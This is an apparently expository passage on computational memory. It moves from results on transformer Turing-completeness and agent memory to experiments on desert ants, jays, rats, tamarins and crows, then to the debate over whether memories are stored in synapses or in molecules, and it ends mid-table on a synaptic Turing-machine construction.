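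Cui and colleagues object that Jiang and colleagues, like most others who have made this claim, assume numbers with unlimited precision and a context window that always has room for the whole history. In their view, the proofs concern a family of transformers, with a larger one for each longer task. They compare this to circuits, which need a new design for each input length.

The same distinction reconciles two apparently contradictory results about summarising. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that transformers that summarise their steps can simulate Turing machines if the size of the model increases with the logarithm of the tape space that the computation needs. Cui and colleagues prove that summarising reduces a system to a finite automaton if the model and the length of the summary are fixed in advance.

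A transformer whose weights stay the same while its window gets longer is harder to classify. Li and Wang constructed one in 2025. Zhou and Lu (2026) count it as Turing-complete in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, while Cui and colleagues place it among the families. The classification depends on whether the window is part of the machine's description or part of its tape, the same question that arose earlier about a laptop's memory chips. Users of commercial language models cannot lengthen the window at will, so Cui and colleagues' classification fits those products better. But if the window can grow without any change to the weights, it does the same job as a tape.

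Qiao and colleagues argue that a longer context window is not always enough. They study transformers that encode position using rotations, a widely used method. At a fixed precision, the position codes eventually repeat, and the influence of some tokens becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Such a transformer cannot do arithmetic on expressions of arbitrary length, even if it writes out its steps.

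With unlimited precision, the difficulty is that each token's influence fades. For a transformer with D layers and an input of n tokens, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token other than the last can change the output by at most a constant times

(ln n)ᴰ⁻¹ / n.

With three layers, this bound is 250 times smaller for a million tokens than for a thousand. The correct answer to an arithmetic problem may depend on a single digit, so the gap between the transformer's score for the right token and its scores for other tokens cannot stay above any fixed value as the input grows. Jiang and colleagues' theorem requires only that suitable weights exist. Qiao and colleagues also prove that training has zero probability of reaching such weights, under certain assumptions about training and about how many ways the model may write out its steps. They leave open whether a transformer of the kind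 they study, with unlimited precision, could be Turing-complete without these assumptions.

Qiao and colleagues prove the opposite result, with finite precision, for an agent that can write to a memory. They also compared a single language model with such an agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. The single model received the whole expression and could reason in writing before it answered. For the agent, a memory held the expression, the model chose the next operation and worked out its result, and a simple program wrote the result back into the expression. With GLM4.5-air, accuracy was 72.92% for the single model and 83.38% for the agent. On expressions with 30 operations, the agent's accuracy was 18 to 35 percentage points higher for the three models tested, but on short expressions it was sometimes lower, because one wrong step makes the final answer wrong.

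The single model could also write down its steps, so the experiment does not compare a system with memory to one without it. The agent's advantage may come from doing only one small operation at a time while a program finds and replaces the numbers.

A transformer can also keep its working outside the steps it writes. Zhou and Lu study looped transformers, which pass their internal values through the same layers several times before producing each token. In their construction, a transformer that loops ten times carries out ten steps of the simulated machine for each token it writes, and needs a window only a tenth as long. The total stored information does not shrink in proportion. The contents of the tape are spread over the values that the transformer saves from each pass through the loop, so someone reading its text would not find them.

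## Experiments on what animals and people must store

The second step of the argument, that cognitive systems compute functions that systems without read-write memory cannot, depends on what animals and people do. Nobody can yet read an animal's memories out of its brain, so experimenters infer them from behaviour. They compare two animals, or one animal on two occasions, in the same surroundings after different pasts. If the behaviour differs in a way that fits the pasts, something must have preserved the difference. Nerode's theorem gives the number of pasts that a machine must distinguish to perform a given task. Experimenters work in the opposite direction, finding pasts that an animal does distinguish and so setting a minimum on its number of states.

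The inference fails if the record is outside the animal, for example in a scent trail or the smell of buried food. Experimenters therefore devote much of their effort to removing such cues.

### The desert ant's way home

Ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search the Sahara alone for insects killed by the heat. According to Wehner, Michel and Antonsen (1996), in *Visual Navigation in Insects*, an ant takes a winding path out but heads straight back to the nest once it finds food. It can do this on salt pans without landmarks, and it never lays a scent trail.

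In the displacement test, an experimenter picks up an ant that is about to go home and releases it somewhere else. The ant walks in the direction and for the distance that would have taken it home from where it was picked up, then searches for the nest there. Nothing at the new site could have supplied that direction or distance. If the experimenter releases an ant that has already walked home at the same site, it starts searching at once.

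The simplest quantity that would produce this behaviour is the ant's total displacement from the nest. Suppose an ant makes four straight moves.

| Move | Running total afterwards |
|---|---|
| 10 m north | 0 m east, 10 m north |
| 50 m east | 50 m east, 10 m north |
| 30 m north | 50 m east, 40 m north |
| 20 m west | 30 m east, 40 m north |

The ant has walked 110 m but is only √(30² + 40²) = 50 m from the nest. To get home, it reverses its total and walks 50 m in a straight line, about 37° west of due south. If someone first carries it 200 m east, its total does not change, so the same walk ends 200 m east of the nest.

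A real ant turns constantly, so it has to update the total every stride or every few strides. A stride of length s in direction θ, measured clockwise from north, adds s sin θ to the eastward part and s cos θ to the northward part. A 13 mm stride at 30° adds 6.5 mm east and 11.3 mm north. The ant gets the direction mainly from the pattern of polarised light in the sky.

Wehner and colleagues hold that ants keep only a running total of their distance and direction from the nest and do not store the details of the path. Some of the evidence comes from errors ants made when experimenters had them walk to food through a channel with one bend and then released them on open ground. Their homeward courses were wrong by an angle that depended on the sharpness of the bend and the relative lengths of the two stretches. A rule that updates distance and direction after each small movement, using approximate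 arithmetic instead of sines and cosines, reproduced these errors closely. But Wehner and colleagues warn that a rule that describes the behaviour may not be the mechanism that produces it.

The total must also persist while the ant sits still. Gallistel points out that if it shrank with time, the ant's brain would represent the ant as getting closer to home when it wasn't moving. A loss of 1% a minute would reduce a total of 100 m to about 55 m in an hour, and *Aggressive conflict used as landmark information in homing desert ants* reports that some foraging runs last longer than an hour.

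These demands require some memory, but not much. An ant needs 40,000 different totals to tell apart positions a metre apart within a square 200 m on each side, and 16 two-way switches can represent that many. A finite automaton can do the task because the ant's range is limited.

### Stilts and stumps

*The Ant Odometer* (Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf, 2006) tested whether ants measure distance by their strides. The ants learned to walk 10 m along a straight channel from their nest to a feeder. The researchers caught them at the feeder, glued pig bristles to some ants' legs to make stilts, and cut other ants' legs halfway along the shin to make stumps. Each ant then received a piece of food and walked home along a parallel channel. When an ant reaches the place where it expects the nest, it turns round and begins to run back and forth, so the researchers could see how far each ant expected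 to walk.

They tested the same ants again after the ants had walked from the nest to the feeder on their altered legs. The table gives the median distance at which 25 ants in each group searched, and the average stride length of other ants with the same kinds of legs.

| Legs | Stride | Legs changed at the feeder | Same legs both ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13.0 mm | – | 10.20 m |
| Stilts | 14.8 mm | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
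| Stumps | 8.6 mm | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The ants misjudged the distance only if their legs had changed between the outward and homeward walks. Injury cannot explain this, because the same ants were accurate in the later test. A timer cannot explain it either. Normal ants averaged 0.31 metres a second, so they took about 32 seconds to walk 10 m. Ants on stilts averaged 0.29 metres a second and would have covered only 9.4 m in that time.

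The sizes of the errors fit less well than their directions. Strides on stilts were 13.9% longer than normal, which predicts a search at about 11.6 m, not the observed 15.30 m. Wittlinger's team raised the prediction to 14.25 m by assuming that the ants ran at 0.48 m per second, because faster ants take longer strides. This correction is not convincing, since the ants on stilts were much slower than that. For the ants on stumps, the prediction was about 6.8 m, and its difference from the observed distance could be due to chance. The experiment is strong evidence that ants measure distance by something connected with their strides. The researchers doubt that the ants literally count, and suggest that the brain adds up some signal that accompanies walking.

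### The number of updates

In 2021, Gallistel estimated that an ant must update its total about a million times on a one-kilometre trip. He concluded that its brain must produce two million distinguishable symbols in less than an hour, a million for each of the two parts of the total.

The estimate is based on an ant's pace of 1 mm. Wittlinger's team measured a stride of 13.0 mm, which gives about 77,000 strides per kilometre. A stride is a complete cycle of the legs and contains two steps, so an ant that updated at every step would still make only about 154,000 updates. At normal walking speed, an ant that updated once per stride would make 24 updates a second, compared with about 310 a second with Gallistel's 1 mm pace.

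The correction matters less for the size of the store, since telling apart a million distances takes 20 two-way switches and telling apart 77,000 takes 17. A store also does not need a new part for every update. A car's odometer with six wheels can show a million readings.

Gallistel also assumes that every stride must produce a distinguishably different total, but the ants' behaviour doesn't show this. A store could stay unchanged after most strides and increase by 10 cm after a random 13% of them. Over 10 m, its total would be right on average, with a typical error of about 0.9 m. The middle half of the normal ants in Wittlinger's experiment searched within a range 2.4 m wide, so a store this crude would be accurate enough.

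### Remembering two feeding places

Ants remember where they have found food, and can return there days later by reversing the vector (the distance and direction) that brought them home. This takes more than a running total that disappears when the ant gets home, which would be only a changing state.

Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues (2024) tested whether ants can combine such memories in *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*. They trained ants to visit feeder A, 4.5 m from the nest, and feeder B, 5.7 m from the nest and 45° away from A. Each ant made four runs to A, four to B and two more to A, always in channels whose walls hid everything but a strip of sky. The researchers then removed the food and opened a new channel that ran in both directions from A, past the position of B, 4.1 m away, on one side and equally far on the other.

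Of 60 trained ants, 40 went towards B before they first turned back, compared with the 30 expected by chance. Of 17 other ants that had visited only A, 8 went left and 9 went right. The trained ants' searches then shifted towards B. An ant that sees only a narrow strip of sky makes predictable compass errors, and the searches peaked closer to where these errors would place B than to B's true position. This is good evidence that the ants relied on stored vectors.

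If A is due north of the nest, B is 4.03 m east and 4.03 m north of the nest. Subtracting the vector for A gives the route from A to B, 4.03 m east and 0.47 m south. An ant could do this subtraction, or it could walk until its running total matched the vector it had stored for B. Either way, it needs access to a vector from an earlier journey and its present position at the same time. But the channel made the task easier, because the ant had only two directions to choose from.

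The ants' stored vectors are also less flexible than entries in a notebook, which could hold one vector for the way out and an unrelated one for the way back. Voegeli and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers repeatedly carried ants from a feeder to a nearby site, from which they could reach the nest only by a curved route. Even after dozens of trips, the ants never learned independent vectors for the two directions. When their homeward vector shifted, their outward vector shifted by the same angle and remained its exact reverse. Ants can store a vector and use it later, but this experiment gives no sign that they can rewrite the outward and homeward vectors separately.

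### What, where and when

Gallistel also relies on experiments with jays, which hide food and, in his view, remember many separate facts about each hiding place. Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson published the best-known experiment in 1998. Scrub jays prefer moth larvae to peanuts, but larvae rot and peanuts keep. In each trial, a jay hid one of these foods in one side of a tray of sand, and 120 hours later it hid the other food in the other side. Four hours after that, it could search both sides, when the larvae were either 4 or 124 hours old.

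One group of jays had learned that larvae are rotten after 124 hours. For another group, the experimenters had always replaced old larvae with fresh ones. In the tests, the experimenters removed all the food and put in clean sand, so smell could not guide the birds. The first group searched mainly for the larvae after 4 hours and mainly for the peanuts after 124 hours. The other group preferred the places with larvae after both delays, so the first group had probably not just forgotten where the old larvae were.

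The experiment requires a jay to tell apart only four possible pasts, since the larvae can be on either side and can be fresh or old, so two switches would be enough memory. The result is evidence about which kinds of fact a jay can combine, but not about how many it can hold. The jay might also judge the larvae's age by how faded its memory of them is, without storing a time.

Experiments on timing show more directly that an animal compares a stored quantity with a changing one. In 1981, the psychologist Seth Roberts published experiments in which rats pressed a lever for food that became available 20 seconds after one signal began and 40 seconds after another. On some trials, the signal stayed on and no food came, and the rats pressed fastest at around 20 or 40 seconds, depending on the signal, and then slowed down. A rat can do this only if something in it tracks the time since the signal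 began and something else preserves the duration from earlier sessions.

Roberts also interrupted the signals. Suppose the 40-second signal goes off after 10 seconds and comes back 10 seconds later. If the rat's internal clock kept running through the gap, its pressing would still peak about 40 seconds after the signal first came on. If the clock restarted from zero, the peak would come at about 60 seconds, and if it paused and then resumed, at about 50. The rats' peaks were closest to the time predicted by a pause, so the rats had kept the time counted before the gap.

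The rats' timing errors grew roughly in proportion to the duration being timed. This limits how much an animal has to store. If an animal can tell two durations apart only when they differ by at least 10%, it can distinguish 73 values between one second and 1,000 seconds, and seven switches can represent them all.

People must store far more to remember pictures. Gallistel cites experiments in which people recognised thousands of pictures they had seen once, for a few seconds or less. If each of 1,000 pictures may or may not have appeared, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible pasts. To tell these pasts apart without error, a person would need the equivalent of 1,000 switches, which could be registers or connections between nerve cells.

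### Nested patterns

A finite automaton of reasonable size could do all of these tasks. Experimenters looking for a richer kind of memory have used patterns that no finite automaton can recognise at every length. In 2004, Fitch and the psychologist Marc Hauser played strings of syllables to small monkeys called cotton-top tamarins. A woman spoke the A syllables and a man spoke the B syllables. In one pattern the voices alternated, as in ABAB, and in the other a row of A's came before an equal row of B's, as in AABB. The tamarins heard examples of one pattern, and the experimenters then watched for signs of surprise at strings that broke it. The tamarins learned the alternating pattern easily but not the equal rows.

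In *The Use of Formal Language Theory in Studies of Artificial Language Learning*, Rogers and Hauser examine what such an experiment can establish. An animal that has heard only AAABBB might have learned any of several rules, so the test strings have to distinguish between them. The table lists, for each rule, the strings that should surprise an animal that has learned it.

| Rule learned | AABBB | AABBBB | AAAABBBB |
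|---|---|---|---|
| All A's come before all B's | no | no | no |
| The same, with an even total length | yes | no | no |
| Equal rows of up to three | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal rows of any length | yes | yes | no |

A finite automaton can apply every rule in the table except the one for equal rows of As and Bs of any length. An animal that reacts only to AABBB may have learned only that the length is even, and one tested on strings no longer than the training ones could succeed by memorizing a short list. Even an animal that passed all three tests would not need a stack, because a single counter is enough.

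Failure is ambiguous too. Tamarins might fail on equal rows because the pattern is harder than alternation in some other way, and not because they lack a particular memory. Alternation is among the simplest patterns that a finite automaton can recognise, since a listener needs to remember only the last syllable. Other patterns that a finite automaton can recognise are hard even for people. Rogers and Hauser give the example "people who were left by people who were left ... left", with the rule that "by people who were left" must occur an even number of times. Checking this rule, which is parity, takes two states, but few English speakers would notice it without looking for it.

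Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, trained crows to peck at brackets in nested sequences such as { [ ] }, then had them arrange pairs of brackets in combinations they had not met before. The crows did about as well as children and better than macaques, and continued to produce nested sequences when the researchers added more brackets. He and Wu cite crows and monkeys as learners that extend a rule from short sequences to longer ones.

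Two pairs of brackets are a weak test, however. Four brackets can be ordered in 24 ways, two of them nested, so random pecking would succeed about 8% of the time. A crow that had learned only to peck opening brackets first would succeed half the time. If it then pecked the partner of the bracket it had just pecked, it would always succeed, because only one bracket would be left. This strategy is not enough for three pairs, because after ( { [ ] the crow must choose between } and ), and the correct choice depends on the order in which it pecked ( and {. Longer sequences are therefore better evidence that crows remember order, but a finite automaton can easily handle a depth of three.

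### How people handle nesting

People do not manage much deeper nesting in ordinary speech. "The cat the dog chased ran away" is clear enough, but most listeners lose track in "The cat the dog the boy owned chased ran away". Rogers and Hauser note that such sentences are usually unclear at first hearing when they have more than two or three levels.

Shallow nesting can still require many states, because a listener has to remember which nouns are waiting for their verbs. If three nouns are waiting and each could be any of 1,000, there are 10⁹ possibilities, which thirty on-off switches can represent. The difficulty of nested sentences is therefore evidence against a stack of unlimited height, but not against some kind of organised store.

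In *Do Humans Use Push‐Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center‐Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) asked whether that store is a stack. Adults learned either a nested order, in which A, B and C are followed by the partners of C, B and A, or a crossed order, in which they are followed by the partners of A, B and C. The adults then had to produce longer sequences than those in training. A stack returns the last item first, so it suits the nested order, whereas a queue suits the crossed one.

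A queue can also produce the nested order, but only by searching from the start of the list for each item. A person goes through A, B and C to find C, then A and B to find B, and then only A. Each search is shorter than the last, so the pauses between touches should get shorter too. A stack requires no search. The pattern of pauses and errors suggested that people used a queue for both orders, and they found the crossed order easier. This agrees with the common finding that repeating a list backwards is harder than repeating it forwards. The Chomsky hierarchy would instead suggest that the nested order is easier, since crossed patterns of unlimited length need a more powerful machine than nested ones.

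Either store would have produced the same correct sequence, so only the timing distinguished them. Timing can also be evidence against a queue. Ferrigno and colleagues describe another experiment, in which monkeys had learned to touch items in the order A to G. When the monkeys saw only B and F, they touched B first and responded faster than when they saw B and C. Monkeys that went through the list item by item should have been slower for B and F, which are further apart.

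### Granger's classification

Granger argues that human abilities match those of a machine whose memory consists of nested stacks, meaning that the items on a stack can themselves be stacks. Such a machine is more powerful than an automaton with one ordinary stack but much less powerful than a Turing machine. The evidence comes mainly from language. Since the 1980s, linguists have worked out which sentences native speakers accept, and several research groups independently arrived at similar limits. Some languages have constructions that no automaton with one ordinary stack can handle, such as the crossed order of certain groups of nouns and verbs in Dutch. But no known language needs the full power of a machine with a tape as long as the input. Granger finds that animal communication needs at most one stack, and birdsong often needs no more than a finite automaton.

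He also gives a mathematical reason to expect a limit there. A machine that uses only one stack at a time can do no more than nested stacks allow, and anything stronger needs several stacks that it can use independently. He thinks people exceed this limit when they have paper or a recorder, as Turing's calculating person does.

The classification treats sentences as if they could be nested to any depth, an idealisation that Noam Chomsky's argument from language also uses. In measurements, people handle only two or three levels. Granger has no comparable measurements for most other human abilities, such as judging what someone else believes, so extending the classification from syntax to cognition in general is conjecture. He also acknowledges that a large enough finite automaton could reproduce any finite body of data, and that no experiment can completely confirm which class of machine produced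 it.

We also can't infer from a correct answer how the brain stores the information it used. An ant 30 m east and 40 m north of its nest could store those two numbers, or a distance of 50 m and a direction of about 37° east of north. With exact arithmetic, either pair leads the ant home along the same line. Gallistel thinks the brain is more likely to store the eastward and northward distances, for mathematical reasons.

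## Evidence from neurons and molecules

Many different kinds of store could produce the same behaviour, so the third step of the argument also needs evidence from nervous tissue. Most neuroscientists look for the store in synapses, the changeable connections between nerve cells. A synapse's strength determines how much an impulse in the sending cell affects the receiving cell. But Gallistel thinks the store consists of molecules inside the cells.

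### Gallistel's case against the synapse

In 2017, Gallistel argued that nothing in a nerve cell can read a number from a synapse. In the standard model, a synapse of strength w that receives impulses at rate r has an effect of w × r on the receiving cell. If the effect is 28, the strength could be 7 and the rate 4, or 14 and 2. The receiving cell has only the product, so it cannot recover the strength.

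The argument fails if the rate is fixed in advance. If a circuit always reads a synapse with the same signal, say a rate of 4, an effect of 28 can only mean a strength of 7. So the argument is a reason to look for a circuit that sends a standard signal to a chosen synapse, but it does not rule one out.

Trettenbrein, who supports Gallistel, raises another objection in *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory*: the strength of a learned association depends on several aspects of the experience at once. Ten pairings of a tone and a puff of air half a second apart might leave a synapse as strong as twenty pairings a full second apart, and nothing could then recover the number of pairings or the delay from that strength. This is a serious problem for the usual learning rule, which strengthens a synapse when the cells on both sides of it fire together, but it does not apply to every rule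 by which a synapse might change.

Synapses seem to have enough capacity to store numbers. Gallistel cites a study that found at least 26 distinguishable sizes of synapse in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Each synapse could therefore store log₂ 26, or about 4.7, bits, and five synapses could hold any number up to a million. He objects that nobody has proposed a code by which synapses represent numbers.

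RNA and DNA, by contrast, have an obvious code. Both are chains of units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds, so a chain can encode a number in base four at two bits per unit. Gallistel's favoured candidates are microRNAs, short strands that already take part in signalling inside cells. He also mentions proteins that switch between two stable shapes, and chemical tags on DNA.

Gallistel's figures for energy and speed come mainly from a 2021 paper. Cells power most of their work with a molecule called ATP. Adding a nucleotide to a chain uses one ATP, while sending a single impulse and passing it on to other cells uses about 100 million. For an ant on a one-kilometre trip, he estimates that storing its position in two RNA strings would use less than 100 ATP. Each string needs 21 bits, or 11 nucleotides.

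That figure covers writing the strings only once. If the ant's brain made two new strings after each of the million updates he assumes, it would use 22 million ATP, which is still less than one impulse uses. But impulses would have to carry information about the ant's movements to any store, whether synaptic or molecular, so much of the energy use is the same for both.

Speed is a greater difficulty. Cells build such chains at 10 to 100 nucleotides a second, so an 11-unit string takes at least 0.11 seconds. An ant that takes 24 strides a second has about 0.04 seconds for each stride. A molecular store could keep up if it changed only the digits that differ after each stride. Adding 1 to a number in base four changes an average of one and a third digits, so 24 additions a second would take about 32 changes a second. Nobody has found an enzyme that does this arithmetic in a nerve cell.

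A long-term store must also last. Fitch (2023), in *Cellular computation and cognition*, notes that the best-known form of synaptic strengthening lasts for hours or days. Changes in dendritic spines, the small outgrowths that carry most excitatory synapses, last a few months at most, whereas some memories last a lifetime. Trettenbrein cites microscope studies of the motor cortex in which spines continued to appear and disappear even when the animals were learning nothing. But Guang Yang and colleagues, who published one of those studies in 2009, found that a small fraction of the spines formed during learning persisted, and proposed that these spines preserve the memory.

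Turnover is at least as big a problem for RNA. Akhlaghpour, who supports a molecular theory, gives its average half-life as about seven hours. After a week, or 24 half-lives, about one strand in 17 million would remain unless the cell kept making copies. Akhlaghpour suggests that cells might copy RNA back into DNA, which can last a lifetime. The best evidence that healthy adult human nerve cells rewrite their genes in this way comes from one disputed study. Fitch agrees that synapses cannot be the only long-term store, but points out that no known mechanism translates a pattern of synaptic strengths into a sequence of nucleotides. He looks instead to the shape of a cell's branches and to chemical marks on its DNA.

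### Piccinini's reply

Piccinini reviewed Gallistel and King's book on the blog Philosophy of Brains in 2010. He agrees that many tasks need a read-write memory, but argues that neuroscience already has room for one. He points out that Gallistel and King themselves describe two ways to build such a memory from mechanisms that neuroscientists accept. Activity circulating among nerve cells could hold information briefly, and changed connection strengths could hold it for longer. He finds their reasons for dismissing these options unconvincing.

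McCulloch and Pitts's idealised cells show how simple the short-term version could be. A cell that excites itself keeps firing after a single impulse until an inhibitory impulse stops it. It stores one bit, which other cells can set, clear and read. Seventy such cells could hold the ten durations in the earlier example, seven for each, and a few more could select which duration to read. Digital computers consist of parts much like these, and Piccinini describes such computers as a very specialised kind of neural network.

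He also objects that researchers tested the molecular theory in the 1950s or so and eventually abandoned it for lack of evidence, and that Gallistel and King show no awareness of this. Akhlaghpour dates the theory to the 1960s, when several researchers proposed that every idea has its own large molecule with a particular sequence, and agrees that interest had largely faded by the 1970s. Researchers then could not read the RNA sequences in a single nerve cell, so their failure to find a molecular code is only weak evidence against one.

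Gallistel and King compare the missing memory to the gene, which biologists rightly accepted before anyone knew its physical form. Piccinini replies that the instruments of the time could not reveal the structure of DNA, whereas scientists worked out the basic structure of the nervous system a century ago. His reply is good for the brain's wiring but weaker for the molecules inside a living nerve cell, which are much harder to observe during learning.

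### The ant's running total as a test case

Gallistel and King devote a chapter to a model of dead reckoning that Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton published in 1997. The model represents an animal's position as a patch of activity that moves across a sheet of cells as the animal moves. Each cell excites its neighbours and inhibits all the others, which keeps the patch together. Gallistel and King present the model as typical of its kind and argue that its faults illustrate the problems that arise without a read-write memory.

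In *Dead Reckoning in the Desert Ant*, Mole defends network models with a simpler example, which Ulysses Bernardet and colleagues published in 2008. It has 5,151 cells and 5,187 synapses. One group of 36 cells represents compass directions ten degrees apart, and another cell represents speed. Together they drive 36 more cells, one for each direction. Only the cell for the current heading fires, at a rate proportional to the ant's speed, and it sends impulses to its own column of 100 memory cells. An impulse has a 5% chance of switching on each cell in the column, and cells that switch on stay on, so the number of active cells in a column reflects how far the ant has travelled in that direction.

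To find the overall direction, the network adds up the columns, giving positive weight to directions near the one it is testing and negative weight to those far from it. Suppose 40 cells are active in the north column and 30 in the east column, and the weights follow a cosine. The score for a direction φ degrees east of north is then

40 cos φ + 30 sin φ.

The score is 49.9 at 40°, 49.6 at 30°, and lower for the network's other directions, so the network chooses 40°. The correct answer is about 37°. The way home is the opposite direction. Bernardet's team used a bell-shaped curve instead of a cosine because they thought it was more biologically realistic. With paths recorded from real ants, the network's error was around 20°, which Mole describes as comparable to the ants' own error. Bernardet's team did not develop the part of the model that would give the distance home.

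The table compares the two models on four of Gallistel and King's objections.

| Objection | Samsonovich and McNaughton | Bernardet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Over two billion connections in one of seven sheets, although an ant has only hundreds of thousands of nerve cells | 5,187 connections |
| Edges of the map | Treats the animal's world as the surface of a doughnut, which has no edges | Has no map |
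| Timing | Fixes the total activity in each sheet, which avoids the problem of inhibitory signals arriving at different times | Combines at most 36 signals, all from the same group of cells |
| Noise | No test reported | No test reported, though its memory cells already switch on at random |

The table does not show that the network's count falls behind the distance on long trips, unless the columns are larger or the chance of switching a cell on is smaller. As a column fills up, fewer cells remain to be switched on. About 51 of the 100 cells should be on after 14 impulses, but only about 76 after 28. Mole notes that enlarging the network would take relatively few extra cells and connections.

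The remaining objection concerns how long the memory lasts. Gallistel and King argue that a network can preserve a quantity only by passing it around a loop, and that any error in the loop builds up. At ten passes a second, if each pass multiplies the quantity by 0.99, only 37% of it remains after ten seconds (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If each pass multiplies it by 1.01, it grows to 2.7 times its original size. Bernardet's cells seem to avoid this problem by staying on. But Mole concedes that known cases of persistent firing last tens of seconds at most, whereas ants walk for tens of minutes.

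He solves this by copying the pattern of active cells into loops. Each cell is either on or off, so the loop need not preserve an exact quantity. A signal that shrinks from 1 to 0.99 still exceeds the receiving cell's threshold, and that cell sends it on at full strength. Nobody had built or tested this version of the network. Mole accepts that the memory cells partly vindicate Gallistel and King, since these cells act as something like a read-write memory. He denies only that such a memory needs an undiscovered molecular mechanism, and he limits this claim to dead reckoning.

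### Cooling an ant before it goes home

Researchers have since located much of the circuitry involved. In 2017, Thomas Stone, Barbara Webb, Stanley Heinze and colleagues published recordings from tropical bees' central complex, a structure in the middle of the insect brain. Some cells responded to the direction of polarised light, and others to how fast the scene moved past. The team proposed a circuit, based on the known anatomy, in which different cells accumulate the distance travelled in different directions. The circuit is similar in principle to Bernardet's columns.

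Two groups reported in 2022 that the fruit fly's central complex adds vectors to work out the fly's direction of travel. A wave of activity across a row of cells represents each vector. The position of the wave's peak gives the vector's direction and the peak's height gives its length, so adding two waves cell by cell adds the vectors. For example, 40 cos x and 30 sin x sum to 50 cos (x − 37°). Gallistel had argued that vector arithmetic is evidence for operations on strings of numbers stored in an engram. The fly's brain adds vectors using firing rates instead, at least when the vectors describe its present movement.

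These recordings do not show what stores the total while the insect sits still. To investigate this, Ioannis Pisokas and colleagues caught ants that had walked away from the nest, cooled them until they were unconscious, and released them after they recovered (*Anesthesia Disrupts Distance, but Not Direction, of Path Integration Memory*, 2022). The ants still headed in the right direction for home but no longer walked the right distance.

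From this result, Pisokas and colleagues concluded that cooling reduces the amounts that make up the ants' stored total by the same proportion. Suppose an ant has recorded 30 m east and 40 m north. If cooling halves both amounts, leaving 15 m and 20 m, the ant's direction is unchanged and its distance falls from 50 m to 25 m. If cooling instead removed 20 m from each, the remaining 10 m and 20 m would point about 10° away from the correct line.

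They also concluded that circulating activity cannot store the ant's running total, because cooling silences nerve cells and would have erased it. This counts against the loops that Mole added to Bernardet's network. The researchers proposed a molecular process that depends on the cells' activity. Such a process could change the strength of synapses, so the experiment does not favour RNA in particular. But it shows that at least part of the total can survive without continuous firing.

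### Memories that outlast synaptic changes

Gallistel regards an experiment on Purkinje cells as the clearest evidence for storage inside cells. Purkinje cells are large nerve cells in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. An animal that repeatedly hears a tone shortly before a puff of air to the eye learns to blink at the right moment. Purkinje cells control this response by briefly pausing their otherwise rapid firing.

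Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues reproduced this training in 2014 with electrodes in ferrets whose forebrains had been disconnected. As Gallistel describes it, one electrode stimulated the fibres that would normally carry the tone signal and, after a fixed interval, another stimulated the fibre that would carry the air-puff signal. After 30 to 200 or more pairings, the Purkinje cell paused its firing for about as long as the trained interval. The pause's length did not depend on how long the tone signal lasted, so that signal's timing could not have supplied it. The pause persisted when drugs blocked inhibition from other cells, but stopped when drugs blocked a particular receptor molecule on the Purkinje cell.

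This is good evidence that a single cell can learn a duration without a network to time it. In 2017, the same laboratory showed that one cell can learn two pauses, each matching a different interval. But the receptor is at the synapses that carry the first signal, so whatever stores the duration could be close to those synapses or deep inside the cell. Nobody has identified the store or found a code in it. A cell that stores two durations and always responds to them in the same way is also far from having an addressable memory.

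In 2014, Shanping Chen, David Glanzman and colleagues studied a longer-lasting memory in the sea slug *Aplysia*. After a series of shocks, the slug withdraws its siphon, a breathing spout, for longer. Part of the process behind this is the growth of new synaptic endings, which pulses of serotonin cause in cultures of the slug's nerve cells. When the team gave the cultures treatments that disrupt memory, the number of endings returned to its original level. The endings that disappeared seemed to be arbitrary, and included some that had existed before the serotonin pulses. In live slugs, the same treatments seemed to erase the learned response, but a little more training, too little to affect untrained slugs, brought it back.

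Something other than the particular endings that grew during training must have preserved a trace. Trettenbrein (2015), in a commentary on the study, argues that synaptic change may result from learning rather than store what was learned. He admits that extending the result to more complex nervous systems is speculative. In live animals, the treatments may also have left some synaptic changes intact, and the trace may have been only a greater readiness to learn again.

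In 2018, Glanzman's laboratory reported that injecting RNA from trained slugs into untrained ones made the untrained slugs withdraw their siphons for longer. This is a general strengthening of a reflex, which RNA could cause by making cells more excitable, so the experiment does not show that RNA can record a particular fact.

Researchers similarly disagree about what a 2015 mouse experiment by Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues shows. The team labelled the cells that were active while mice learned to fear a place, then gave the mice a drug that blocks protein production. The drug kept the labelled cells' synapses from strengthening, and the mice no longer showed fear in that place. But when the researchers activated the labelled cells with light, the mice froze in fear. Trettenbrein takes this as evidence that stronger synapses are not essential for storage. Ryan and colleagues proposed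 that the memory is still stored in a pattern of connections, in which labelled cells connect to which, and that stronger synapses help to retrieve it.

In *The Molecular Memory Code and Synaptic Plasticity* (2023), the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman combines the two theories. In his model, molecules inside cells store a description of how hidden causes produce what the animal senses, and synapses store a quick way to infer the likely causes from what it senses. For example, the molecules might record that a certain place often brings a shock, while the synapses make the animal expect a shock when it sees the place. An experimenter could then erase the synaptic part but not the molecular part, and later training could use the molecular part to restore the synapses. This would explain the return of memory in *Aplysia*, but the model does not specify which molecules store the description.

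### Turing machines built from synapses, assemblies and RNA

Several researchers have designed read-write memories out of biological parts. Such a design can refute the claim that a certain kind of part could never be used to build a read-write memory, but it is not evidence that any brain works that way.

Cabessa (2019), in *Turing complete neural computation based on synaptic plasticity*, stores whole numbers in synapses. The construction relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse becomes stronger if the sending cell fires just before the receiving cell and weaker if it fires just after. In Cabessa's version, each strengthening moves the synapse halfway from its current value to 1.

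| Stored number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |

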